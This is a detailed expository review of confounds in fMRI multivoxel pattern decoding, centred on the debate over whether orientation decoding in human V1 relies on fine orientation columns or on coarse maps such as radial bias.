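# Confounds Behind Successful fMRI Pattern Decoding

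## What pattern decoding measures and how it can mislead

Pattern decoding, also called multivoxel pattern analysis (MVPA), is a way of analysing brain scans, usually from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to predict from a person's brain activity what that person saw, did or chose at the time. When the classifier succeeds, researchers often conclude that the brain region they analysed represents the thing predicted, such as the tilt of an edge or the rule of a task. Successful decoding alone does not justify that conclusion, because a classifier can use any consistent difference between two conditions, including unintended ones.

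### What the scanner records

fMRI measures neural activity only indirectly, through blood oxygen. Active tissue receives more oxygenated blood than it uses, and the surplus alters the magnetic signal. The change is small and late. *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback* puts it at 0.5 to 1.5% in most areas, with a peak 5 to 6 seconds after the neurons fire. The signal then dips below its starting level and recovers by about 20 seconds, according to *Functional Neuroimaging in Traumatic Brain Injury*. Two events a few seconds apart therefore leave overlapping traces, a fact that matters later.

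The image consists of voxels, small volumes usually 2 to 3 mm on a side. *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success* gives a density of roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of grey matter, so even a 2 mm voxel full of grey matter pools about 400,000 neurons.

Much of the debate about decoding concerns V1, the primary visual cortex, which is the first cortical area to receive most visual input. Its retinotopic map spreads the visual field over centimetres of cortex, so that neighbouring parts of V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the field. Within that map are orientation columns, patches less than a millimetre wide whose neurons prefer the same edge orientation. *Feasibility of functional magnetic resonance imaging of ocular dominance and orientation preference* gives 0.5 to 1 mm for the patches over which preference shifts. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*,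 give about 2 mm for humans, which looks more like the width of a full set of orientations than of one column. At 0.5 to 1 mm per patch, a 3 mm voxel covers between nine and 36 patches, with every orientation among them. Ordinary fMRI cannot resolve the columns, although Yacoub, Harel and Uğurbil (2008), in *High-field fMRI unveils orientation columns in humans*, mapped them with a stronger scanner.

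### From a scan to a classifier

Ritchie and colleagues explain the procedure with an imaginary experiment. A person in the scanner views gratings (striped patches) in two orientations over many trials, and the researcher tests whether the orientation can be identified from activity in V1.

The raw data are a time course for each voxel, collected in several runs (unbroken stretches of scanning). The researcher has to reduce this to one number per voxel per presentation, usually by modeling the slow rise and fall that a trial should produce and estimating its height by regression. *The Spatial Precision of Contextual Feedback Signals in Human V1* fitted a separate height for every trial, while *Neural representation of three-dimensional acoustic space in the human temporal lobe* pooled the sounds from each location within a run and fitted one height per location. *Knowing with Which Eye We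 See* used a cruder method, shifting the images by 3.2 seconds to allow for the lag and averaging those from the same block of stimulation. The resulting list of numbers, one per voxel, is the response pattern.

A linear classifier multiplies each voxel's response by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*). Training sets the weights and the threshold to the values that best sort the training data.

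Suppose there are two voxels and four trials of each orientation. The numbers are invented, but the example follows a diagram by Kriegeskorte and Douglas. Both voxels share a fluctuation that is unrelated to the stimulus and takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Voxel 2 contains only this fluctuation. In voxel 1, a horizontal grating adds 1 to the fluctuation and a vertical grating subtracts 1.

| Trial | Horizontal, voxel 1 | Horizontal, voxel 2 | Vertical, voxel 1 | Vertical, voxel 2 |
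|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Voxel 2 is useless alone, since its values are identical for the two orientations. Voxel 1 is hardly better, because no threshold on its values sorts more than five of the eight trials correctly. But voxel 1 minus voxel 2 is +1 on every horizontal trial and −1 on every vertical trial, so a classifier with weights of +1 and −1 and a threshold of zero gets all eight right. It would also get new trials right as long as the two voxels kept fluctuating together. For example, a horizontal trial with values 10 and 9 and a vertical trial with values 10 and 11 have the same value in voxel 1, but their differences are +1 and −1.

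Voxel 2 contains no information about the stimulus, but it gets as large a weight as voxel 1 because the classifier uses it to cancel noise. A map of classifier weights is therefore a poor guide to where the information is, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against using it as one.

### The classical analysis

The older method analyzes each voxel separately. It uses a general linear model, a regression on the expected time courses, to predict the voxel's signal from the experimental conditions, and tests whether the mean response differs between conditions. Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025) point out in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* that decoding instead predicts the condition from the voxels.

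In the table above, the classical analysis finds no significant difference between horizontal and vertical in either voxel. Voxel 1 averages 6 for horizontal and 4 for vertical, but its values vary so much that a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.3. Voxel 2 averages 5 for both. With enough trials, the difference in voxel 1 would reach significance, so the advantage of decoding here is greater sensitivity.

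Decoding also changes what counts as a finding. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, imagine a region that is active except when the person sees an object. On an activation reading, the region responds to everything except objects. On an information reading, it is an excellent object detector, because its silence is as informative as a response. Hebart and Baker count six differences between decoding and activation analysis, and argue that only two of them, the joint analysis of voxels and the focus on information, are needed for the benefits people want from decoding. The other four come from the tools researchers customarily use. One of these is ignoring which condition gave the larger response, which causes problems when researchers combine results across people.

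### Accuracy, chance and groups

A classifier with hundreds of weights can fit its training data perfectly even when the data are pure noise, so only its accuracy on other data is informative. In cross-validation, the researcher trains the classifier on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until each part has served as test data once. Each division into training and test data is called a fold. In fMRI, the test data are typically a whole run, partly because data from the same run share features unrelated to the task.

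The accuracy must then be compared with chance level, which is the accuracy expected if the data carry no information about the condition. Chance level is 50% for two equally frequent conditions, but it shifts when one is more frequent. *Stimulus-invariant auditory cortex threat encoding during fear conditioning* had twice as many trials with a safe sound as with a threatening one in one of its contexts, so a classifier that labeled every trial there "safe" would be 67% accurate. The researchers estimated chance level by shuffling the labels and repeating the classification 1,000 times.

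Even with balanced conditions, noise produces 50% accuracy only on average. Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, simulated 5,000 experiments with 512 voxels of random activity and tested on held-out blocks. The accuracies centred on 50%, but a single experiment could easily land between 60 and 70%. Standard tests were unreliable here because the folds reuse one another's data and so are not independent. When Schreiber and Krekelberg tested each block ten times and treated every test as a separate coin flip, a binomial test declared 16% of the noise data sets significant instead of the nominal 5%. A permutation test did hold the rate at 5%. In this test, the labels of entire blocks are shuffled and the analysis is rerun many times, and the real accuracy counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

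Decoding accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a region responds to something. Hebart and Baker note that accuracy depends heavily on how much researchers average the data before classification, so 55% in one study may reflect a larger effect than 70% in another.

To generalize beyond their participants, researchers commonly compute one accuracy per participant, subtract chance, and test whether the group's average exceeds zero. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Reveals Auditory Motion Information in MT+* used this method. Accuracy reflects whether two conditions differ in a given person, but not which one gave the larger response. Suppose condition A produces the stronger response in half the participants and condition B in the other half, by the same amount. The classical group average of A minus B is zero, but the accuracies are above chance in everybody, and so is their mean. This is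 useful if each brain has its own code for A and B, but misleading if the difference comes from something trivial that happens to run in opposite directions in different people. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, showed that decoding can pick up such confounds, which the classical analysis correctly removes. Woolgar, Golland and Bode likewise trace the problem to the use of a summary that ignores direction.

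### Predicting and representing

Saying that a region's activity predicts a behaviour is different from saying that the region represents it, although the two sound like reports of the same result. In a passage that the science blogger Neuroskeptic quotes in *fMRI*, Todd and colleagues objected only to the second claim.

Activity can predict X if it differs reliably when X differs, but representing X requires more. Ritchie and colleagues define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas similarly require that the pattern serve the function of conveying the information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Some writers require less, such as Guassi Moreira and Silvers, who allow that voxel patterns encode stimulus features even if the brain never uses that information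 for behaviour. Under this looser definition, decoding comes close to proving representation, but the claim is much less interesting, and the disputes are about the stricter definition.

The 2006 Pittsburgh Brain Activity Interpretation Competition shows that a classifier can predict accurately while relying on voxels that do not represent what it predicts. Entrants used fMRI data to predict how viewers had rated segments of a film, and the winning predictions were excellent. According to Hebart and Baker, the winners were data scientists who acknowledged having known little about the brain, and many of the voxels their classifier relied on lay in the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities. Hebart and Baker suspect that these voxels were informative because of head motion and changes in physiological noise such as heartbeat and breathing.

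Head motion in this case is a confound, meaning something other than the hypothesized code (the neural representation the researchers believe they are reading) that varies with the decoded condition and could let a classifier succeed. In the table of two voxels, suppose that the person finds horizontal gratings harder to judge, and that the +1 and −1 in voxel 1 come from effort. The numbers would be the same, so the classifier would still score eight out of eight, and it would do so again on another day if horizontal gratings stayed harder. Activity in the region would still predict orientation, but this would no longer support the claim that the region represents orientation, because a region that responds to effort and not to orientation would produce the same data. This may not be a problem for someone building a device to guess what a person is looking at. Hebart and Baker say that such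 a source can and should be used if it is present wherever the device has to work. But researchers studying the brain could not conclude from these data that the region represents orientation, and a perfect correlation between effort and orientation makes the problem worse.

Inferring that a brain region represents whatever can be decoded from it can fail even without a confound. Kriegeskorte and Douglas observe that one picture of a cat and one picture of a dog must produce different patterns in the retina, so a decoder could tell them apart there, although nothing in the retina sorts animals by species. Training the decoder on some cats and dogs and testing it on others would show whether it can distinguish the species or only the particular pictures. Ritchie and colleagues go further and reject the inference in general.

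### Three kinds of misleading success

*The signal comes from a different neural source.* A classifier can decode the intended variable from a region that does represent it, yet rely on some other feature of the region's activity. The standard example is orientation decoding in V1, which may depend on orientation preferences that change gradually across centimetres of cortex instead of on the orientation columns. Higher accuracy won't show which source the classifier uses, but an experiment that separates the two can, for instance by changing the stimulus so that the coarse preferences change and the columns' preferences do not. If the classifier's success follows the coarse preferences, it is no longer evidence for the claim about columns.

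*The conditions differ in a second variable.* For instance, if someone finds one of two task rules harder, a classifier could tell the rules apart using a region that tracks effort. Slides from a course at NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health, distinguish confounds in the experimental design from confounds in the results. Researchers can balance the order of trials before the first scan. They can't set response times in advance, so they have to measure them and test whether decoding still works when the conditions are matched on response time. Comparing averages can miss a confound. Hebart and Baker construct a case in which two conditions have the same mean response in each of two voxels, but one condition varies more from trial to trial in one of the voxels. A linear classifier still beats chance. Greater head motion in one condition could in principle cause this difference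 in variability.

*The training and test data are not independent.* Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the training. When Schreiber and Krekelberg split random activity into training and test sets by individual time points, their classifier scored well above 50%, because the sluggish blood response had made neighbouring time points alike and neighbours usually belonged to the same condition. The accuracy was an artefact of the split, so even the more modest claim that the activity predicts the condition was false. Holding out whole blocks brought the average back to 50%. A good general check is to run the complete analysis on simulated noise with the timing of the real experiment, since any average above chance must then come from the procedure. Neither precaution helps against a second variable. If a person moves more in one condition in both the training and test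 runs, cross-validation will count the movement as a success.

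## Orientation decoding in V1: fine columns or a coarse map

Researchers agree that V1 represents orientation and that a classifier can decode orientation from it, but they disagree about whether the classifier's information comes from the orientation columns or from a coarse map. V1 is a good place to settle the question because physiologists have mapped its columns in animals, so at least one of the possible sources is well understood.

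### The 2005 experiments

Two groups reported orientation decoding on the same day in April 2005. In *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, Kamitani and Tong (2005) showed four people gratings in eight orientations, 22.5° apart. Each grating filled a ring around the point of fixation and flashed on and off for 16 seconds, and each orientation appeared 20 to 24 times. The stripes moved to a random position with every flash, so no part of the ring was consistently brighter for one orientation than another. Kamitani and Tong averaged each 3 mm voxel's signal over the 16 seconds, trained linear classifiers on 400 voxels from V1 and the neighbouring area V2, and tested them on a run not used for training.

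The root mean squared errors of the predictions for the four people were 17.9°, 21.0°, 22.2° and 31.2°, compared with 52.8° for random guessing among eight orientations. Most wrong predictions were of a neighbouring orientation, and few were of the perpendicular one.

In a control experiment, subjects viewed separate gratings in the left and right halves of the visual field. Activity in each hemisphere predicted the grating on the opposite side with 96.1% accuracy, but the grating on the same side with only 54.9% (chance was 50%). This rules out explanations based on eye movements or anything else that would affect the whole visual cortex at once.

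In *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli from activity in human primary visual cortex*, Haynes and Rees (2005) showed four people 30-second blocks of gratings in only two orientations, tilted 45° to the left or right. Among the 100 V1 voxels that responded most strongly to the gratings, about 30% significantly preferred one orientation, compared with the 5% expected from noise. The preferences were also repeatable, with correlations across voxels of 0.47 to 0.83 between the two halves of the experiment.

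The classifier had to identify a grating's orientation from a single brain image. The best voxel alone gave about 60% accuracy, and 20 to 50 voxels together gave about 80%. Average activity across V1 did not differ between the two gratings, so a classical analysis of the whole region would not have distinguished them.

Haynes and Rees then hid the gratings by flashing each one for 17 milliseconds between much longer masking patterns. Participants guessed the orientation correctly 50.3% of the time, about chance, but a classifier using 100 voxels of V1 was correct about 57% of the time.

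### How a large voxel could carry information from small columns

Both groups favoured what became known as the hyperacuity account. In vision, hyperacuity is the ability to detect offsets smaller than the spacing of the receptors in the eye. The account similarly holds that many coarse measurements, each slightly biased, together carry finer information than any one of them. It has five premises.

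1. Orientation columns are narrower than a voxel. Kamitani and Tong give a width of 0.3 to 0.5 mm in monkeys.
2. Voxels sample the columns unevenly. Haynes and Rees point out that the preferred orientation sometimes stays the same for 1 to 2 mm and sometimes jumps, and that voxels cut through the folded cortex at odd angles. Kamitani and Tong add that blood vessels might draw unevenly on the columns, which would bias the signal even if the columns themselves were perfectly regular.
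3. Each voxel therefore has a slight surplus of some orientation, large enough to detect above the noise.
4. The surplus is stable, so a voxel has the same preference in the training data and the test data.
5. The surplus differs from voxel to voxel, so a classifier can combine the voxels into a pattern that identifies the orientation.

These premises show that columns *could* support decoding, but to conclude that they do, we must also assume that the same voxels don't carry a larger orientation signal from another source. Most of the later argument is about that assumption.

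We can estimate the expected surplus by assuming that a voxel pools N patches whose preferred orientations are independent. We represent each preference as an arrow of length 1 and double its angle, so that horizontal and vertical point in opposite directions and cancel. The average of N such arrows has a typical length of 1/√N. The voxel therefore keeps about 20% of a single patch's tuning with 25 patches, and about 10% with 100.

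Real columns aren't independent. Neighbouring columns progress through the orientations in order, so their tuning cancels much more completely. If every eight patches complete one cycle of orientations, a voxel covering 25 patches contains three complete cycles, which cancel exactly, and one leftover patch. The voxel therefore keeps 1/25, or 4%, of a patch's tuning, instead of the 20% expected from independent columns. A voxel covering 100 patches has four left over and keeps about 2.6% instead of 10%. Any tuning that survives at these higher percentages depends on irregularities in the layout. It is also optimistic to assume that a voxel pools only the patches within its boundaries, since Kamitani and Tong note that the blood response spreads several millimetres beyond the active neurons, which adds patches to the pool.

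A classifier can distinguish orientations better by combining voxels. If M voxels have equally strong biases and independent noise, the separation between two orientations, relative to the noise, grows as √M. In this ideal case, 400 voxels give 20 times the separation of one. Noise in neighbouring voxels is not independent, so the true gain is smaller, but combining voxels still explains how those that are nearly useless alone could work well together.

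Kamitani and Tong tested the idea in a simulation. They sampled a row of 100,000 columns with 100 voxels and shifted the voxels slightly from trial to trial to imitate small movements of the brain. When the preferred orientation advanced by a constant step from column to column, decoding was poor. When they added random variation to the steps, decoding resembled the results from real brains. Without the simulated movements, the classifier could decode orientation from the regular columns too. The simulation makes the hyperacuity account plausible, but it contained no coarse map, so it could not show which source the classifier relies on in a real brain.

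### Why the source mattered outside V1

If a classifier could detect columns in V1, where researchers knew they existed, it might also reveal equally fine structure in areas whose layout was unknown. Kamitani and Tong suggested applying their method to colour, motion and features in other sensory and motor systems. *A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis in visual cortex* (Sapountzis, Schluppeck and colleagues, 2010) described pattern analysis as one of two heavily used methods for studying the selectivity of neurons on a "subvoxel" scale. In a review, Tong and Pratte (2012) stressed that orientation decoding was surprisingly accurate, given that V1 organizes this information mainly in submillimetre columns.

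The same reasoning persists in work on monkeys. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* treats pattern analysis as a way around the limited resolution of a standard scanner. Its classifiers distinguished two orientations in V1 with about 66% accuracy in each of two macaques, and the study then compared areas along the visual pathway.

The source of the decodable signal also affects what a failure to decode means. Suppose a classifier cannot use activity in the prefrontal cortex to distinguish two task rules. If classifiers can generally exploit irregularities smaller than a voxel, the failure is some evidence that the region does not distinguish the rules. If they need a coarse map, the failure is very little evidence of that, because neurons for the two rules could be finely intermixed.

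### A coarse map of orientation

The main rival explanation is radial bias, a stronger response to orientations that point toward the centre of gaze. A vertical grating points toward the centre of gaze directly above and below it, and a horizontal grating does so to the left and right. With this bias, the vertical grating produces slightly more activity in the parts of V1 that handle the regions above and below the centre of gaze, and the horizontal grating produces slightly more in the parts that handle the regions to the left and right. These parts of V1 are far enough apart for fMRI to separate, so a classifier could tell the gratings apart without any information from the columns.

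Both 2005 studies had considered this explanation and rejected it as the main one. Haynes and Rees found no difference in orientation bias between the parts of the ring where their gratings were radial and the parts where they were tangential. Kamitani and Tong divided their voxels into 16 groups by direction from the centre of gaze and set every group's average response to the same value on every trial. The mean decoding error rose only from 22.7° to 26.7°.

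However, Kamitani and Tong's adjustment may have removed less than they intended. It equalized each group's average but left differences between voxels within the group. If some voxels in a group have a stronger radial bias than others, their responses will still exceed the group's average when the grating is radial, and a classifier can use that difference.

Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, looked for the map directly. They showed three people a grating in a ring 4.5° to 9.5° from the centre of gaze. The grating turned through 16 orientations in a repeating 24-second cycle, spending 1.5 seconds on each. If a voxel has a preferred orientation, its signal should rise and fall once per cycle, so they fitted a sinusoid with a 24-second period to each voxel's signal and read the preference from the time of its peak. To cancel the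 delay that the blood response adds to the peak, they turned the grating the other way in half of the runs, reversed those recordings in time and averaged them with the rest.

They mapped angular position in a separate session. A pair of checkerboard wedges on opposite sides of fixation rotated at the same speed, and the peak of each voxel's response gave its preferred position. Under radial bias, a voxel's preferred orientation should equal its angular position.

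The match was clear, though far from perfect. Freeman and colleagues measured it with a circular correlation, which is 0 if two sets of angles are unrelated and 1 if they agree up to a constant shift. The correlation was 0.52 across the three people and 0.40, 0.53 and 0.65 individually. The constant shift was within 9° of zero in each person, so the preferred orientations pointed toward the centre of gaze. Among the half of voxels with the most reliable orientation responses, the correlation was 0.78, which suggests that noise accounts for much of the disagreement.

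The position map also predicted new orientation data as well as other orientation data did. Freeman and colleagues fitted sinusoids to half of the orientation runs and correlated them with the other half. The median correlation was 0.31 when they took the time of the peak from the orientation data and 0.33 when they took it from the position data. The wedges produced responses about five times as large as the gratings did, so the position estimates were probably less noisy.

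A coarse orientation map in V1 could originate before the cortex. Freeman and colleagues cite evidence that the branches of nerve cells in the outer retina extend toward the fovea, the centre of the retina, and that neurons in the thalamus that relay signals from the eye to the cortex share this bias. They did not see a clear map near the centre of gaze, where fMRI signals are harder to measure. The map could also come from vignetting, a change in the response to a grating caused by the aperture that bounds it, but *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* still found a radial bias after excluding vignetting.

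### Is the map enough, and is it needed?

To test whether the map is sufficient for decoding, Freeman and colleagues grouped voxels by angular position and averaged the orientation responses in each group. Irregularities in the columns should mostly cancel, because they should vary independently across voxels at the same angular position. A radial bias should survive because those voxels prefer the same orientation. Decoding stayed well above chance even with very few groups. When they averaged the same number of voxels in random groups, accuracy fell to chance.

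A classifier can therefore decode orientation without differences between neighbouring voxels, though such differences may still help when they are available.

The test of necessity removed the map and kept everything else. Let *y* be a voxel's signal during the orientation experiment, and let *x* be a sinusoid that peaks when the grating matches the voxel's angular position. Freeman and colleagues computed

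*r* = *y* − [(*y*·*x*)/(*x*·*x*)] *x*,

where the dot stands for multiplying two time courses point by point and adding the products. The fraction is the amount of *x* contained in *y*, so the remainder *r* has no component left with that timing. They then decoded the 16 orientations again.

| Data given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original orientation data | 54% |
| After removing a sinusoid with random timing | 43% |
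| After removing the sinusoid predicted from angular position | 20% |
| Chance level | 6.25% |

The comparison with random timing shows that the procedure itself lowers accuracy somewhat, but most of the loss came from removing the map. Accuracy was still 20%, more than three times chance, which seems at first to prove that another source remained.

Freeman and colleagues didn't read it that way because they could remove the map only as accurately as they had measured it. Noise affected each voxel's estimated position, and they had to align brain images from different days. If a voxel's estimate was slightly off, part of its radial bias would stay in the data, and a classifier could use it.

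Freeman and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by repeating the wedge experiment with two of the participants and using the first session to remove the position map from the second. They also added noise so that decoding before the removal was as accurate as it had been for orientation. Columns play no role in decoding the position of a wedge, so any accuracy left afterwards had to come from imperfect removal. The 20% left for orientation fell within the 68% confidence interval of this benchmark, so a radial map alone would have left roughly that much.

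The argument is good, but it depends entirely on the benchmark, which came from two people. A result inside the interval is also compatible with a small contribution from columns, so "necessary" is too strong. Later papers sometimes confuse falling to the benchmark with falling to chance. In the introduction to *Radial bias is not necessary for orientation decoding*, Pratte, Sy and colleagues (2016) wrote that Freeman's accuracy had fallen to chance, although they explained the benchmark correctly later in the paper. If accuracy really had fallen to chance, which was 6.25%, the case against columns would not have needed a benchmark and would have been much harder to attack.

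### The argument from spatial filtering

Swisher, Gatenby and colleagues tried in 2010 to separate the two sources by spatial scale. Smoothing an image (low-pass filtering) keeps gradual changes and weakens differences between neighbouring voxels. Subtracting the smoothed image from the original (high-pass filtering) does the opposite. According to Freeman and colleagues, Swisher's group found that smoothing reduced orientation decoding and that decoding stayed well above chance after high-pass filtering. Swisher's group concluded that the information came from irregularities in the columns and the blood vessels that supply them, and that decoding did not require a coarse signal such as radial bias.

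The conclusion follows only if a coarse map produces a purely coarse signal. Freeman and colleagues tested that assumption by applying the same filters to the responses to their wedge stimuli. Decoding of angular position also declined with smoothing and survived high-pass filtering, and its curves were nearly identical to those for orientation. Since position decoding does not depend on orientation columns, this pattern cannot be evidence for them.

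Even a coarse map contains fine spatial components. Angular position changes steadily across V1 and then reverses at the border with V2, so its profile across the border looks like a triangle. The corner of the triangle has fine components as well as coarse ones, and the folding of the cortex adds more fine components. High-pass filtering removes the gradual slope but leaves these fine components, which still differ between stimuli.

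Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps or globally coherent orientation stimuli*, point out that smoothing with a Gaussian kernel is mathematically reversible, so strictly speaking it destroys no information. But it shrinks some components of the pattern, which affects common classifiers such as the support vector machine. A drop in accuracy after smoothing therefore depends partly on the classifier.

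Freeman's answer removes filtering as evidence for columns without turning it into evidence against them. Two different sources could give the same filtering curve.

### Decoding on another day

For two participants, Kamitani and Tong trained classifiers on one day and tested them on another. With 31 days between the sessions, the error was 18.9°, compared with 17.9° within a session. With 40 days between them, it was 21.7°, compared with 21.0°. They took this as a sign that orientation preferences were a stable property of the visual cortex.

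Freeman and colleagues thought columns were an unlikely source of the orientation signal because voxels' orientation preferences were similar across sessions. No one lies in a scanner in exactly the same position twice, so each voxel covers slightly different tissue in each session. If a voxel's preference came from a surplus of columns tuned to one orientation, it should change between sessions, while a map that varies over centimetres should hardly change. When one of their participants repeated the orientation experiment, the two orientation maps had a circular correlation of 0.69.

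Kamitani and Tong estimated that their sessions were aligned to within 1 mm. If a 3 mm voxel moves by 1 mm along one axis, it still covers two-thirds of its original tissue, so much of a columnar surplus should remain. The hyperacuity account therefore predicts a noticeable but partial loss of accuracy between days. The error increased by 1.0° and 0.7°, which fits a coarse map better. This evidence is modest because it comes from two people and the alignment is uncertain.

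### Spirals and shuffled patches

Radial bias should not help a classifier distinguish two stimuli whose edges are equally far from radial everywhere, such as a clockwise and an anticlockwise spiral of the right shape. Every edge in one spiral is tilted 45° from the line to the centre of gaze, and every edge in the other is tilted 45° the other way, so the two spirals' edges are perpendicular at every point. If radial bias were the only source of orientation information, both spirals would produce the same pattern of activity and a classifier would perform at chance.

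In *Discrimination of the local orientation structure of spiral Glass patterns early in human visual cortex*, Mannion, McDonald and Clifford (2009) decoded the sense of spirals made of paired dots, in which the direction of each pair suggests a local orientation. Alink and colleagues did the same with solid spirals in 18 people, using 2 mm voxels. They also cut their gratings and spirals into 36 tiles and exchanged alternate tiles between the two versions of each. The two resulting stimuli were still perpendicular to each other in orientation at every point, but they looked like similar patchworks.

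| Pair of stimuli | Accuracy in V1 (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| Gratings tilted left and right | 77% |
| Clockwise and anticlockwise spirals | 69% |
| Gratings with tiles exchanged | 64% |
| Spirals with tiles exchanged | 62% |

The 69% accuracy for spirals rules out radial bias as the only source of information. Accuracy was significantly lower for spirals than for gratings, as one would expect if radial bias helped with gratings. The results for the exchanged tiles show that a classifier does not need the two stimuli to differ in overall form. Such a difference could have mattered if, for example, higher areas recognized the form and sent signals back to V1.

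However, spirals do not rule out every coarse map. Suppose V1 responds slightly more to vertical edges than to horizontal ones. Along the diagonal from lower left to upper right, one spiral has vertical edges and the other has horizontal edges, and along the opposite diagonal this is reversed. Each spiral would therefore produce more activity in a different pair of quadrants, and a classifier could use this difference even though the spirals are perfectly balanced for radial orientation. Alink and colleagues did find a vertical bias in the responses to their spirals, but it was only about ±0.02% of the signal, while the gratings and spirals raised the signal by more than 2% overall.

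Freeman, Heeger and Merriam (2013), in *Coarse-Scale Biases for Spirals and Orientation in Human Visual Cortex*, made this the basis of their reply. According to the commentary *The basis of orientation decoding in human primary visual cortex*, they could use each voxel's preferred position in the visual field and its coarse orientation preference to predict how accurately spirals would be decoded. Coarse biases are therefore sufficient to explain the decoding of spirals, as the averaging test had shown for gratings. However, by 2013 the explanation needed a coarse preference that was not purely radial, whereas in 2011 a single radial map was supposed to explain everything.

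The exchanged tiles are harder to explain in this way. A radial bias would still make the two versions differ, but the difference would alternate from tile to tile and largely cancel over any larger area. Consistent with this, accuracy for the exchanged tiles fell to chance when Alink and colleagues smoothed the data with a kernel of 12 mm or more, while the intact stimuli remained decodable up to 24 mm. But the bias was puzzlingly weak. When Alink and colleagues fitted a radial preference to the exchanged gratings, it was about a tenth as strong as for intact gratings, yet accuracy was still 64%. They suggested that part of the coarse map arises from interactions within V1 or feedback from higher areas, and so requires a coherent orientation across the whole stimulus. This would be hard to reconcile with a purely retinal origin.

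They also subtracted the average response of each of 36 patches of V1, and accuracy did not fall significantly for any of the stimuli. This test has the same weakness as Kamitani and Tong's adjustment, because gradients within a patch remain. Gratings were also harder to decode from the outer part of the ring than from the part nearer the centre of gaze. Freeman's radial map was clearest in the periphery, so one might have expected the opposite if decoding relied only on that map. But V1 also responded more strongly to the inner part of the stimuli, which could account for the difference.

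Small head movements should blur fine patterns more than coarse ones. In Alink's data, people who moved more had lower decoding accuracy, with a correlation of −0.7, but the relationship held at nearly all spatial scales, so it isn't evidence that decoding relies on the fine columns.

Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017) challenged smooth maps more directly in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, which examined a patch of V1 that handles part of one quadrant of the visual field. They found 2 mm voxels with opposite orientation preferences mixed together, and could decode orientation from either set alone. A map that changes smoothly over centimetres cannot give neighbouring voxels opposite preferences, so it cannot be the complete explanation. Columns are an obvious candidate for the rest, but a 2 mm voxel pools many of them, and the result does not show why a voxel prefers one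 orientation over another.

### The benchmark under attack

Pratte and colleagues challenged the removal test itself. The group included Frank Tong, co-author of the original 2005 study, and Jascha Swisher, who had led the work on filtering. They first repeated Freeman's experiment with four new participants and replicated the result. After they removed the map, decoding accuracy was 26%, above the chance level of 6.25% but no higher than the benchmark.

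They then argued that the benchmark was too high. Freeman's procedure removes a sinusoid, which works well if a voxel's response rises and falls smoothly. Responses to the turning grating were close to sinusoidal, but the wedges had sharp edges, so a voxel's response had a narrower peak as a wedge swept across its part of the visual field. A narrow, regularly repeating peak consists of a sinusoid at the basic frequency plus weaker ones, called harmonics, at two, three and more times that frequency. Removing the basic sinusoid leaves the harmonics, which carry information about the wedge's position.

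The benchmark was supposed to measure how much information remains because of imperfect removal, but it also included information in the harmonics, which the orientation data mostly lacked. A second source of orientation information could therefore have been present without raising decoding above the benchmark. When Pratte and colleagues also removed the second and third harmonics, the benchmark dropped, and the remaining orientation decoding was significantly above it in the group and in three of the four people.

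This correction might seem like an after-the-fact statistical adjustment, so they also changed the stimulus. In a second experiment, the wedge faded gradually at its edges, which weakened the harmonics from the start. They used Freeman's original, uncorrected analysis, and orientation decoding was again above the benchmark after they removed the map.

A third experiment kept the original wedge but slowed both stimuli from 24 to 72 seconds per turn, because the sluggish blood response blurs the signal in time. Orientation changes with time in this design, so the signal is also blurred across orientations. A voxel might have two preferred orientations, perhaps because it contains a surplus of two kinds of column. At 24 seconds per turn, its two peaks can be only 12 seconds apart, and the blood response merges them into something close to a single peak. At 72 seconds per turn, they are 36 seconds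 apart and remain visible. With the slower turn, orientation decoding after removal was again significantly above the benchmark.

This result undermines one step in Freeman and colleagues' argument. They reasoned that reliable voxel responses with several peaks would have survived the removal of a sinusoid and raised accuracy above the benchmark. Because accuracy did not exceed the benchmark, they concluded that such responses were negligible. Pratte and colleagues showed that the fast rotation could have smoothed these responses away before the analysis began.

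In their last experiment, they showed each orientation in a separate 16-second block instead of using rotation. They compared models in which a voxel's response has no peak, one peak, or several, with a penalty for unnecessary complexity. Radial bias predicts one peak, at the orientation that points toward the centre of gaze. Many voxels had more complicated preferences than radial bias would produce, even in combination with the other coarse biases that researchers had described.

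The experiments by Pratte and colleagues are strong evidence that radial bias is not necessary for decoding orientation. They do not show that the hyperacuity account is correct, because uneven sampling of columns would produce a complicated preference in a voxel, but so would several overlapping influences, including ones nobody has described yet. They also do not show that radial bias is unimportant, because accuracy dropped in the replication, as it had in the original, once the map was gone.

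Ordinary orientation decoding probably draws on a mixture of signals. Coarse maps contribute substantially, and the origin of the rest is uncertain. High-resolution scans have detected orientation signals at finer scales, so fMRI can measure them under the right conditions, but these scans don't show how much those signals contribute when voxels are 2 or 3 mm wide. Successful orientation decoding in V1 therefore can't serve as a precedent for reading unseen columns in other areas.

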